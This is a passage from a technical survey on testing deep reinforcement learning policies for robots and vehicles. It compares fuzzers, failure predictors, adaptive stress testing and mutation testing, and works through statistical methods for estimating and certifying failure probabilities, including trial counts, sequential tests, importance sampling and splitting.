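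Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. One example is a VNN-COMP benchmark in which a controller uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, though the benchmark's description does not say that the controller was trained by DRL. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an image the camera might see. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network that verification tools can analyse, because it has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may leave out conditions such as glare on wet tarmac.

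An outside assessor may have no model. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators often cannot inspect a robot's internal software, while certificates require access to the equations of motion or the structure of the controller. They therefore score recorded runs against safety rules about behaviour over time, such as how smoothly a robot must turn. This method works for any policy but examines only the recorded runs.

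## Searching for failures in simulation

A good policy can complete thousands of ordinary runs without a crash, so engineers use programs that search for situations in which it fails. The search succeeds as soon as it finds one bad run, so it doesn't have to cover every state in a set, as a proof does. It needs only a simulator that can run the policy, so it also works for networks far too large to verify.

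In each test case, the tester sets the robot's starting state, its surroundings and sometimes a sequence of disturbances. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that crosses rough ground, 15 numbers describe the start and the terrain. In the driving simulator CARLA, 66 numbers set the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles. Trying two values for each of these 66 numbers would take 2⁶⁶ runs, or more than 70 billion billion. Each run is recorded only as "failed" or "did not fail", so a run without a failure doesn't show where to look next unless the tester adds a more detailed score.

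### One round of fuzzing

Fuzzing is an old technique for crashing ordinary software with large numbers of altered inputs. A fuzzer for DRL policies keeps a pool of test cases, called seeds, and repeats five steps:

1. It chooses a seed from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
2. It alters the seed slightly, for instance by making one obstacle higher.
3. It runs the policy from the altered start until the robot fails or the time is up.
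4. It scores the run. A fall goes on the list of crashes. Other runs score well if they earned little reward, for example, or reached unfamiliar states.
5. It adds the altered test case to the pool if the score is high enough.

Suppose the walker easily clears a 30-centimetre obstacle. The fuzzer raises it to 33 centimetres, and the walker stumbles and loses reward but stays up. The fuzzer keeps this test case and in a later round raises the obstacle to 35 centimetres, and the walker falls. Random testing would have discarded the 33-centimetre case and drawn a new obstacle course.

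Fuzzers differ mainly in how they score runs. MDPFuzz favours seeds for which small changes alter the reward a lot. CureFuzz measures novelty with two networks, a fixed network T and a network P trained to match T's output on the states visited so far. The difference ‖T(s) − P(s)‖² is small for familiar states and large for new ones. QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to produce unusual test cases.

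### Twelve hours each

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared these five fuzzers with random testing. Each method ran for 12 hours in each of three environments, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The third environment was MountainCar, a simple game in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. All the policies were fairly reliable, failing 1.1 percent of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6 percent in BipedalWalker and 7.2 percent in CARLA. Two crashes counted as distinct if they differed in their starting conditions or the path that followed.

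| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker runs | CARLA crashes | CARLA runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 444,764 | 157 | 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 359,301 | 291 | 1,909 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 87,379 | 140 | 2,217 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 100,906 | 188 | 2,380 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 7,413 | 77 | 2,067 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 131,919 | 195 | 2,175 |

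Speed explains much of the ranking on BipedalWalker. Random testing completed 60 times as many runs as SeqDivFuzz, which spends much of its time comparing sequences of states. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard seeds so readily that they ran out before the 12 hours were over. CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repeat, which suggests it drops each seed after one crash. If so, its total reflects the number of starting seeds and is little use for judging the policy.

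On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz caused crashes in 5.6 percent of its runs, compared with 3.3 percent for MDPFuzz and 1.8 percent for random testing. In CARLA, where a run takes about 18 seconds, all the methods completed around 2,000 runs, so speed mattered less and guidance mattered more. MDPFuzz crashed the car in 15 percent of its runs, compared with under 7 percent for random testing. However, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count across repeats was 55 percent of its mean, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

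Many of these crashes resemble each other. Kang and colleagues grouped them by starting conditions and, separately, by the path the robot took. On BipedalWalker, one group of paths contained forward falls at low speed and another contained backward falls after the robot failed to regain its footing. QDFuzz's crashes fell into 16.4 groups of paths on average, random testing's into 15.8 and MDPFuzz's into 13. In CARLA, the 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found formed only two groups of paths, while G-Model's 188 formed about ten. Although SeqDivFuzz's crashes had the most varied starting conditions on BipedalWalker (eight groups), they formed only two groups of paths.

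The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting conditions, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining them. The diversity results support that advice better than the small overlap does. If overlap means identical starting conditions, two searches over 15 continuous numbers would almost never find the same ones, even if both explored the same region.

### Crashes that no controller could avoid

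If a fuzzer places a car one metre from a wall at full speed, every controller will crash, so the crash reveals no fault in the policy. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same situation. The second policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker had no failures in random tests, but the best one available for CARLA failed 2.5 percent of the time.

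This rule wrongly excludes every avoidable crash that the second policy also fails to avoid. Suppose both policies were trained in simulators without tables. Both run into the first table they meet, and the rule discards the crash, although a more careful controller would have steered around the table. The rule can therefore hide faults shared by a whole generation of policies. The 2.5 percent figure probably understates the problem, because it is an average over random situations, while fuzzers search for difficult ones. Testers could estimate the loss by sampling discarded crashes and using a planner with full knowledge of the simulated world to search for a safe way through.

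*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a test case is valid if at least one feasible sequence of actions would pass it. This definition does not depend on the skill of one particular policy, but it can be unfair to the controller being tested. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, some sequence of actions would have avoided the collision, but a controller that could not see the pedestrian had no reason to choose it. The second-policy rule has the same weakness when the second policy succeeds by luck. Unavoidable crashes also matter to an operator, who may have to keep the robot out of such situations.

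A second policy can also expose poor decisions that do not end in a crash. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) record a policy's runs during fuzzing and use them to train a challenger without further simulation. They run both policies from the same starting states and report a problem whenever the challenger earns more reward. This produced an average of 2,518 reports per environment, some of which may be trivial because any difference counted, however small. He, Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is near-optimal if the challenger cannot beat it. That does not follow, because the challenger learned only from the policy's own runs and may have learned to make the same poor decisions.

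### Retraining on the crashes

Kang and colleagues next tested whether the crashes could be used to improve the BipedalWalker policy. They retrained it on a mixture of 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal runs, with each crash step ten times as likely to be selected. Then they ran all the fuzzers again for 12 hours. The table compares the crash counts before and after, and adds the number of failures in a fixed set of 1,000 random tests, of which the original policy had failed 16. (The counts before retraining are lower than those in the main experiment, so they are comparable only with each other.)

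| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method | Change in MDPFuzz's count | Change in random testing's count | Failures in 1,000 fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | −24.5% | −8.1% | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | −19.5% | −10.7% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | +26.1% | +47.8% | 17 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | +15.3% | +27.6% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | −6.7% | −17.5% | 16 |
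| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 | +30.7% | +15.1% | 19 |

When each retrained policy was tested with the fuzzer whose crashes it had been retrained on, the policy retrained on QDFuzz's crashes improved the most, with a 41.5 percent reduction in crashes. But MDPFuzz and random testing found more crashes in this policy than in the original, and it failed 19 of the fixed tests, compared with 16 for the original. Retraining had repaired about 12 of the original failures and introduced about 15 new ones.

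SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes, but retraining the policy on them reduced the number of crashes each of the six methods found by 2 to 79.5 percent. Kang and colleagues attribute the reduction to the variety of SeqDivFuzz's crashes. The policy failed 16 of the 1,000 fixed tests both before and after retraining, so these tests did not confirm the improvement, but they are too few to detect a small change. A team that retrains on fuzzing results should at least check the new policy with a different fuzzer.

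The crashes were also useful for training a monitor that predicts falls from the last 25 steps. It was 93 to 100 percent accurate, even on crashes found by other fuzzers. But the crash examples were the 25 steps just before a fall, when the robot may already have been toppling. The experiment did not test whether a warning at that point leaves enough time to prevent the fall.

### Predicting where the policy will fail

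Most fuzzers run the policy on every test case they generate. An alternative is to train a failure predictor that needs little compute, then run the policy only on the cases with the highest predicted risk. The predictor must learn from examples of failure, which are rare when the policy is good. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues describe a policy for a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training runs, fell about once in 110,000 runs.

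Failures recorded during training can guide the search for failures of the final policy. A policy fails often early in training, and the training log records each run's starting conditions x, the stage of training θ and whether the run failed. A network trained on this log predicts f(x, θ), the probability of failure. The tester sets θ to the final stage, draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the policy fails. The predicted probabilities need not be accurate, as long as they rank dangerous starting conditions near the top.

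Across five humanoid policies, the median number of runs needed to find a failure was 33, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If late training introduces an entirely new weakness, the log will have no record of it.

INDAGO, from Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), combines a failure predictor with a search that starts from recorded failures and alters them to increase the predicted probability of failure. In *DreamTest* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues found two problems with how researchers had evaluated such tools. First, many labels in the logs were out of date because the policy had kept learning. When they repeated recorded runs of a parking task with the final policy, the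 failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. Second, searches that start from known failures can return those same failures. In one driving experiment, 33 of the 37 failures found in an average search were exact copies of recorded ones.

DreamTest replaces the direct prediction with a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the robot will observe and do. For a test case c, it generates K predicted runs and calculates

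s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ eₖₜ yₖₜ,

where eₖₜ is the probability that run k ends at step t, and yₖₜ is the predicted probability of failure if it does. If a run has a 30 percent chance of ending early, with a failure probability of 0.9, and otherwise reaches the time limit with a failure probability of 0.1, it contributes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

DreamTest averaged the predictions of ten models and, with 50 simulator runs, found 14.5 new failures in the parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best competing predictor and 0.5 for random testing. In DonkeyCar, a driving task, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best competitor. On a humanoid, it found 21.5 and the best competitor found 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Predicting the whole run also improved the ranking of test cases much less on the humanoid than in driving, probably because the humanoid's starting posture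 largely determines whether it falls.

### The most likely path to failure

A sufficiently hostile environment can make almost any robot fail. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the robot's lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure. It needs a probability model p(x | s) for the disturbance x in each state s, and it searches for the sequence that maximises

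p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all the sequences that end in failure. Like the learned attacks on legged robots, it trains the source of the disturbances by reinforcement learning, but with a different reward. Each step earns log p(x | s). At the end, the searcher receives a large bonus if the robot failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed a failure. Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so among failures the most likely path earns the most.

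Suppose a robot hits a wall if its heading errors over six steps add up to 6 degrees, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Six errors of 1 degree each would cause a collision, and so would one error of 6 degrees followed by five of zero. The first sequence is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely as the second, so it is far more relevant to an engineer.

The search result depends on the probability model, and Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. ANYmal's orientation errors did not change sign at every step, so a model with independent errors could greatly underestimate the probability of a lasting error. The total probability of failure can also be much higher than that of the most likely failure path, because many less likely paths can add up to a larger risk.

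Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is not a DRL policy. They also developed a version that runs a new system alongside an older one and searches for situations in which only the new one fails. This version would suit a retrained policy, which should not fail where its predecessor succeeded. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the disturbances are changes to the camera images that a neural network receives.

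The search algorithm also matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a searcher trained with DRL found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Lee and colleagues' tree search, and found them more efficiently. But Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely disturbances can teach the searcher to choose only harmless ones. The penalty for missing a failure counteracts this, but a useful measure of how close the searcher came to a failure is not always available. They found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian without such a measure by using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems where rewards give little guidance.

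### Crash counts and empty searches

The number of crashes a search finds depends partly on the search method, so it can't be used as a failure rate. On BipedalWalker, between 1.0 and 5.6 percent of runs with the same policy ended in a counted crash, depending on the method. A fuzzer that finds one bad patch of terrain can produce thousands of crashes there, even if a real robot would cross such terrain once a year. To obtain a failure rate, testers have to weight each situation by how often it occurs under the operational profile, which methods for estimating rare events can do.

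A search that finds no failures can be just as misleading, because it can make a policy look safer than it is. Lin and colleagues tested a MountainCar policy that had failed 56 of 100,000 random tests. In 19 of 20 attempts, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure, while random testing needed about 2,200 on average to find one. The failures lay near the middle of the range of starting conditions, but G-Model concentrated on the edges. Its training had not converged, so it produced test cases outside the permitted range, which the researchers moved to the boundary.

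Searches guided by reward can also go wrong when reward doesn't distinguish near misses from easy successes. In a game where the policy balances a pole on a cart, for example, every successful run earns the same 500 points. Lin and colleagues instead start with situations that the task itself makes difficult, such as a fast-moving cart, and spread later tests evenly over the remaining gaps. Their method found the first failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. In MountainCar, where reward is informative and the researchers' guess about the hardest start was slightly off, MDPFuzz needed 96 tests and their method needed 444. A search that finds no failures is therefore more convincing if a second search with different guidance also finds none.

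### Would the tests notice a planted defect?

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by planting defects. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected mistakes that developers had reported online and turned eight types into automatic changes to the training process, such as stopping training too early or choosing a poor discount factor. They trained ten normal policies and ten defective ones, called mutants, in pairs that used the same random seeds.

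Both policies in a pair are then run on the tests, and a statistical test determines whether the mutant did significantly worse. If the normal policy fails 2 of 100 tests, the mutant has to fail at least 10 for the difference to be significant (p < 0.05 in Fisher's exact test). The tests "kill" a type of mutant if they detect the mutant in at least half of its pairs, excluding pairs in which the mutant outperformed the normal policy. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) shows that a different definition of killing can change whether a type of mutant counts as killed.

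Thomas and colleagues compared an easy set of tests with a demanding one chosen by a failure predictor. For one of the parking policies, the easy tests detected 20 percent of the defective policies on average, and the demanding tests detected 95 percent. Some of this difference may be due to the number of tests, which was 50 in the easy set and 100 in the demanding one. On the simulated humanoid, even the demanding tests detected only 10 to 17 percent, depending on the training algorithm, so passing them would be weak evidence that training had gone well. Even a high detection rate would apply only to the types of defect that the researchers planted, which do not include objects missing from the simulator, such as tables.

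### From benchmarks to robots

The 2026 experiments all took place in simulation. Kang, Lin, He and their colleagues used standard benchmark games and walking robots, and Kang and colleagues also used the CARLA driving simulator. Xu and colleagues used parking, driving and humanoid tasks. The test cases mostly varied the starting conditions and left the rest of the run undisturbed, so the results do not show how well these methods would find a harmful sequence of sensor errors or shoves.

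The rankings may also change on a physical robot, where speed of computation matters less. At one run per minute, a robot completes 720 runs in 12 hours, whichever method chooses them. If the crash rates per run on BipedalWalker carried over, random testing would find 13 crashes, MDPFuzz 24 and QDFuzz 40. QDFuzz would then be the best choice, although it came third in the simulated comparison.

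## Estimating the probability of failure from trials

Search methods show how a policy can fail, but not how often it will fail in service. Testers estimate that probability by running trials drawn at random from the operational profile and counting the successes and failures. A trial might be one delivery, one flight or one attempt to pick up an object. This approach works for any policy they can run, but measuring how often rare failures occur takes a great many trials.

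### Trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It then succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above some limit ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who will accept at most a probability δ of passing such a policy therefore needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) and for small ε, n is close to 3/ε.

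| Claimed failure probability | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time at one trial a minute (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 5.7 years |

A policy that fails more than once per 1,000 trials on average has at most a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The 95 percent confidence describes this test, and it does not mean that 95 percent of the policies that pass are good. For example, if a team's training produces only bad policies, all the policies that pass are bad.

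The same formula gives a lower bound on the success rate when every trial succeeds. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the success rate is at least 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. The more common two-sided interval starts at 83 percent because it splits the permitted 5 percent error equally between the lower and upper limits.

In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) taught robot hands to spin pen-like objects, partly by reinforcement learning on the real hand. Policies transferred directly from simulation failed all 50 trials on each of ten tasks. After refinement, the hands succeeded in 98 percent of trials on average, and in all 50 trials on six of the tasks. From 50 successes in 50 trials, we can infer with 95 percent confidence that the success rate on a task is at least 94.2 percent, so the hand may still fail as often as once in 17 attempts. For all six bounds to hold together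 with 95 percent confidence, the 5 percent chance of error must be divided by six, which lowers each bound to 90.9 percent.

### Trials with some failures

If k of n trials fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 4,700 trials if one of them fails, 6,300 if two fail and 7,800 if three fail.

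The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 trials, the number required when one failure is allowed. A policy with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would pass the original test 5 percent of the time. With the option to extend, it would pass 7.6 percent of the time, so the stated confidence is too high.

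Where failures are common, testers usually want an interval for the success rate. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands that learn by DRL or by imitation, uses the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p̂ in n trials, its ends are

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Sixteen successes in 20 trials give an interval from 58 to 92 percent. Narrowing it to about 10 points either side takes around 100 trials.

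### Comparing two policies

Engineers often need to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one. Suppose the new policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials and the old one in 12 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.30, so two equally good policies would often differ by at least this much. Abuelsamen calls the weakness of 20-trial comparisons the most consequential fact about evaluation in this field.

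Pairing the trials can reduce the number needed to compare two policies. The tester puts the object in the same position for both policies and counts only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails, since the rest do not favour either policy. If the policies disagree in 30 percent of pairs and their success rates differ by 20 points, Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect the difference with the usual 80 percent probability. With separate trials, success rates of 50 and 70 percent would require about 93 trials for each policy. The 30 percent is an assumption, because published papers do not report how often policies disagree.

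### Stopping early

Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial. In one such test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 1 in 10,000, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 1,000. A running ratio measures how much more likely the results are under the first probability than under the second. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The tester accepts the policy if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/20.

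A policy with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching the likelihood ratio of 20 needed for acceptance, however often the tester checks the results. With no failures, acceptance takes 3,327 trials, slightly more than under the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 2,560. The test saves trials by rejecting bad policies early. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 100 is usually rejected at its second failure, after about 200 trials.

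Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a similar idea to compare two policies. After each pair of trials, with scores r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, they update the evidence X by

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

X starts at 1, and the program chooses ξ, a number between 0 and 1, using only earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can stop and declare the new policy better once X reaches 20. With pass-or-fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins in a row are enough, because each win multiplies X by 1.5 and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

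The scores can also be grades between 0 and 1, such as the share of the task the robot completed. A policy that fails just before the end then scores higher than one that never moves. On data from more than 4,500 trials on real robots and 2,000 in simulation, Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests of fixed size, and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Their manipulation data come from policies trained by imitation, but the calculation uses only the scores, so it also applies to DRL policies.

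Graded scores measure average progress, not the probability of failure. Suppose one robot always stops after completing 95 percent of a delivery, while another completes nine deliveries in ten and crashes at the start of the tenth. The first robot scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90, even though it never completes a delivery. To support a safety claim, the tester still has to count crashes.

### Counting earlier evidence

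A Bayesian estimate combines the trials with a prior, as in the estimates of transition probabilities for the Markov chain. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n clean trials give a probability of

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹

that the failure probability is at most ε. The uniform prior saves the tester exactly one trial.

Larger savings require evidence, such as trials of the policy's previous version. Suppose that version completed 2,000 trials without failure. If the tester counts them in full, another 994 failure-free trials of the new version support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000. If each old trial counts as half, the tester needs 1,994. The formula does not determine how much the old trials should count. One of Kang and colleagues' retrained BipedalWalker policies introduced more failures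 on the fixed tests than it repaired, which is a reason for caution.

Bayesian estimates do not remove the problem of checking results repeatedly, either. If a tester stops as soon as the calculated probability reaches 95 percent, a policy that fails once in 1,000 trials will pass more than 5 percent of the time.

### Importance sampling

Instead of waiting for dangerous situations to occur, a tester can create them more often than the operational profile would and correct for this afterwards. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s in service and q(s) its probability in the test. The estimate from N trials is

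μ̂ = (1/N) Σ P(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ) · 1_fail(sᵢ),

where 1_fail is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight P(s)/q(s) makes a failure count for less the more the test exaggerates how often its situation occurs. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that q is positive wherever P is.

Suppose a warehouse robot crashes only on wet floors, and most often on a wet ramp. Two testers choose different mixtures of trips:

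| Situation | Share in service | Crash probability | Share in good test | Weight | Share in poor test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 99% | 0 | 10% | 9.9 | 49.9% | 1.98 |
| Wet level floor | 0.9% | 1% | 40% | 0.0225 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Wet ramp | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.002 |

The true crash rate is 0.009 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00029, or 2.9 crashes in 10,000 trips. A thousand ordinary trips would probably contain none. A thousand trips in the good test would contain about 4 crashes on level floor and 100 on the ramp, which gives an estimate of (4 × 0.0225 + 100 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.00029, with a standard error of about 0.00005. Ordinary testing would need roughly 124,000 trips to reach the same standard error.

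The second tester believes that only the ramp is dangerous. A thousand trips of this test include about one on wet level floor, and in 99 of 100 such tests, none of these trips ends in a crash. The estimate is then about 0.0002, with a standard error of 0.00002 calculated from the ramp crashes. It looks precise, but it is a third too low, and its 95 percent interval excludes the true rate. In the remaining test, a single crash with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to 0.0092, more than thirty times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many such tests, although almost every one of them is wrong.

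This problem also affects programs that choose q automatically. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three failure regions, where adaptive methods easily overlook the third and return a biased estimate. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, point out that even a q that covers all the failures can give an estimate with infinite variance. They restrict q to prevent this, but note that finite variance, which the poor test above also has, does not guarantee stable results with a limited number of samples.

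*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a DRL policy for a simulated Go2 robot crossing bumps and dips. A separate network, trained on earlier runs, rated the risk of 10,000 possible terrain shapes, and the test sampled risky shapes more often. About 120,000 runs gave an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs. The weighted test produced at least 681, although many of them carry little weight in the estimate.

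The weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. A common check for this is the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², where W is the weight of a run. In a separate experiment, a real robot arm with an imitation-trained policy tried to put a banana on a plate in 50 weighted trials. The effective sample size was only 12.44, and the estimated failure rate was 11.15 percent, with an interval from 6.2 to 16.7 percent.

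He, Tian and colleagues used the same risk network to choose training data, to decide when a specially trained policy should take over during operation, and to choose test cases. If the network wrongly rates a kind of terrain as harmless, the robot rarely encounters it in training or testing. They mixed in a small share of uniformly chosen terrain, which keeps q above zero, but the estimate can still go wrong in the same way as the second tester's. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with a confidence guarantee for a finite number of samples, which a standard error calculated from the observed weights does not provide.

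### Splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A robot that hits a wall must first come within 1 metre of it, then within 30 centimetres, then within 10. The tester runs ordinary simulations until some reach the first threshold, saves the simulator's state in each of those runs at that point, and restarts many copies from the saved states with new random disturbances. The copies that reach the next threshold provide the starting states for the next stage. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get through each stage.

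If four stages each let through one run in ten, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If the runs are independent, 1,000 per stage (4,000 in total) give an estimate with a relative error of about 19 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision.

Splitting needs a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, so it is rarely possible on a physical robot. It also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance to the nearest obstacle works for a robot that drifts towards a wall, but not so well when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, because the distance falls from several metres to almost nothing without passing through the stages in between.

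### Training until the policy passes

In statistical model checking, a program runs random simulations to bound, with stated confidence, the probability that a policy violates a property. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, make this check part of training. Their policies learn by an evolution strategy, a form of trial and error that changes the network's weights at random and moves them in the direction that earned more reward. The program works as follows:

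1. It calculates a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, assuming a linear model of the robot.
2. It trains the network on a set of scenarios from this region, concentrating on those with the worst results. A scenario is a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances.
3. It checks the policy on new random scenarios. If any of them violates a safety limit or earns too little reward, the program adds it to the training set, resumes training, and later starts the check again from zero.
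4. When the policy passes, the program enlarges the region along one axis and repeats steps 2 and 3. If it finds no policy that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops enlarging along that axis.

The result is a policy, a region and a certificate that, with at least 99 percent confidence, no more than 1 percent of scenarios from the region lead to a violation or to a reward below the stated minimum. By the formula for clean trials, this requires at least 459 successful trials in a row. *SMC-ES*, which introduced the method without the growing region, reports well over 1,000 consecutive successes for its certificates.

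For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region was 6.14 times larger than the one certified by mathematics alone. For a four-rotor drone, it was 224.04 times larger. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so if these factors refer to volume, which the method maximises, the region grew by about 57 percent per axis on average in both cases.

The guarantee for the larger region is also weaker. In the original region, the linear controller is safe from every starting state if the model is right, but the certificate for the larger region allows failures in 1 percent of scenarios drawn evenly from its volume. The drone's original region is only 1/224, or 0.45 percent, of the larger one, so a policy could fail everywhere inside it and still meet the 1 percent limit. Because the original region surrounds the hovering position, where a drone spends much of its time, it needs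 its own test. Curcio and colleagues report no violations there either.

Four kinds of DRL policy, all trained with domain randomization, had failure rates in the enlarged regions of 7.1 to 20.2 percent for the cart and 15.0 to 54.1 percent for the drone. The comparison was uneven, because the DRL policies trained for 4 to 10 hours on a single processor core, whereas the new method used up to 1,000 cores and took 14 hours or more for the drone. *SMC-ES* applied the 1 percent check to published policies for four simulated legged robots, and only 6 of 25 passed. One failed run is enough to fail the check, so failing it does not prove that a policy's failure rate is above 1 percent. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would fail a check of 1,000 runs 63 percent of the time.

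The hardware trials compared the linear controller with two versions of the new policy, one of which was trained with noise. The cart started 10, 20 or 28 centimetres from its target. In still air, the policy trained with noise settled within 1.7 seconds from each position, while the linear controller took about 19 seconds or longer. The drone flew between waypoints in a cage of 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres. When a powerful fan blew at it, both learned policies finished the course and the linear controller failed. These results are encouraging, but the trials measured settling times, lap times and tracking errors rather than a failure rate, and the certificate comes from simulations without a fan.

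Policies from the first stage did much worse outside the simulator used to certify them, although they had passed the same check in the small region. One could not stabilise the real cart, and neither of the two drone policies completed the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the certified region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. The later policies had also trained for longer, so region size may not be the only reason for their success.

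### Whether repeated rounds weaken the confidence

Each failed check leads to more training and another check, so a policy gets many chances to pass. Curcio and colleagues restart the check from zero each time and apply the guarantee only to the policy that finally passes. Each check needs new scenarios, because a policy would too easily pass scenarios it had trained on, but new scenarios do not fully correct for the repeated attempts.

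Suppose training produces a series of policies that each fail slightly more than 1 percent of the time. Each policy has about a 1 percent chance of passing a check of 459 trials. The chance that at least one passes is 9.6 percent over ten rounds and 63 percent over a hundred. *SMC-ES* uses the same δ in every round, so the 99 percent confidence holds for a single check chosen in advance, but not for the first policy that passes.

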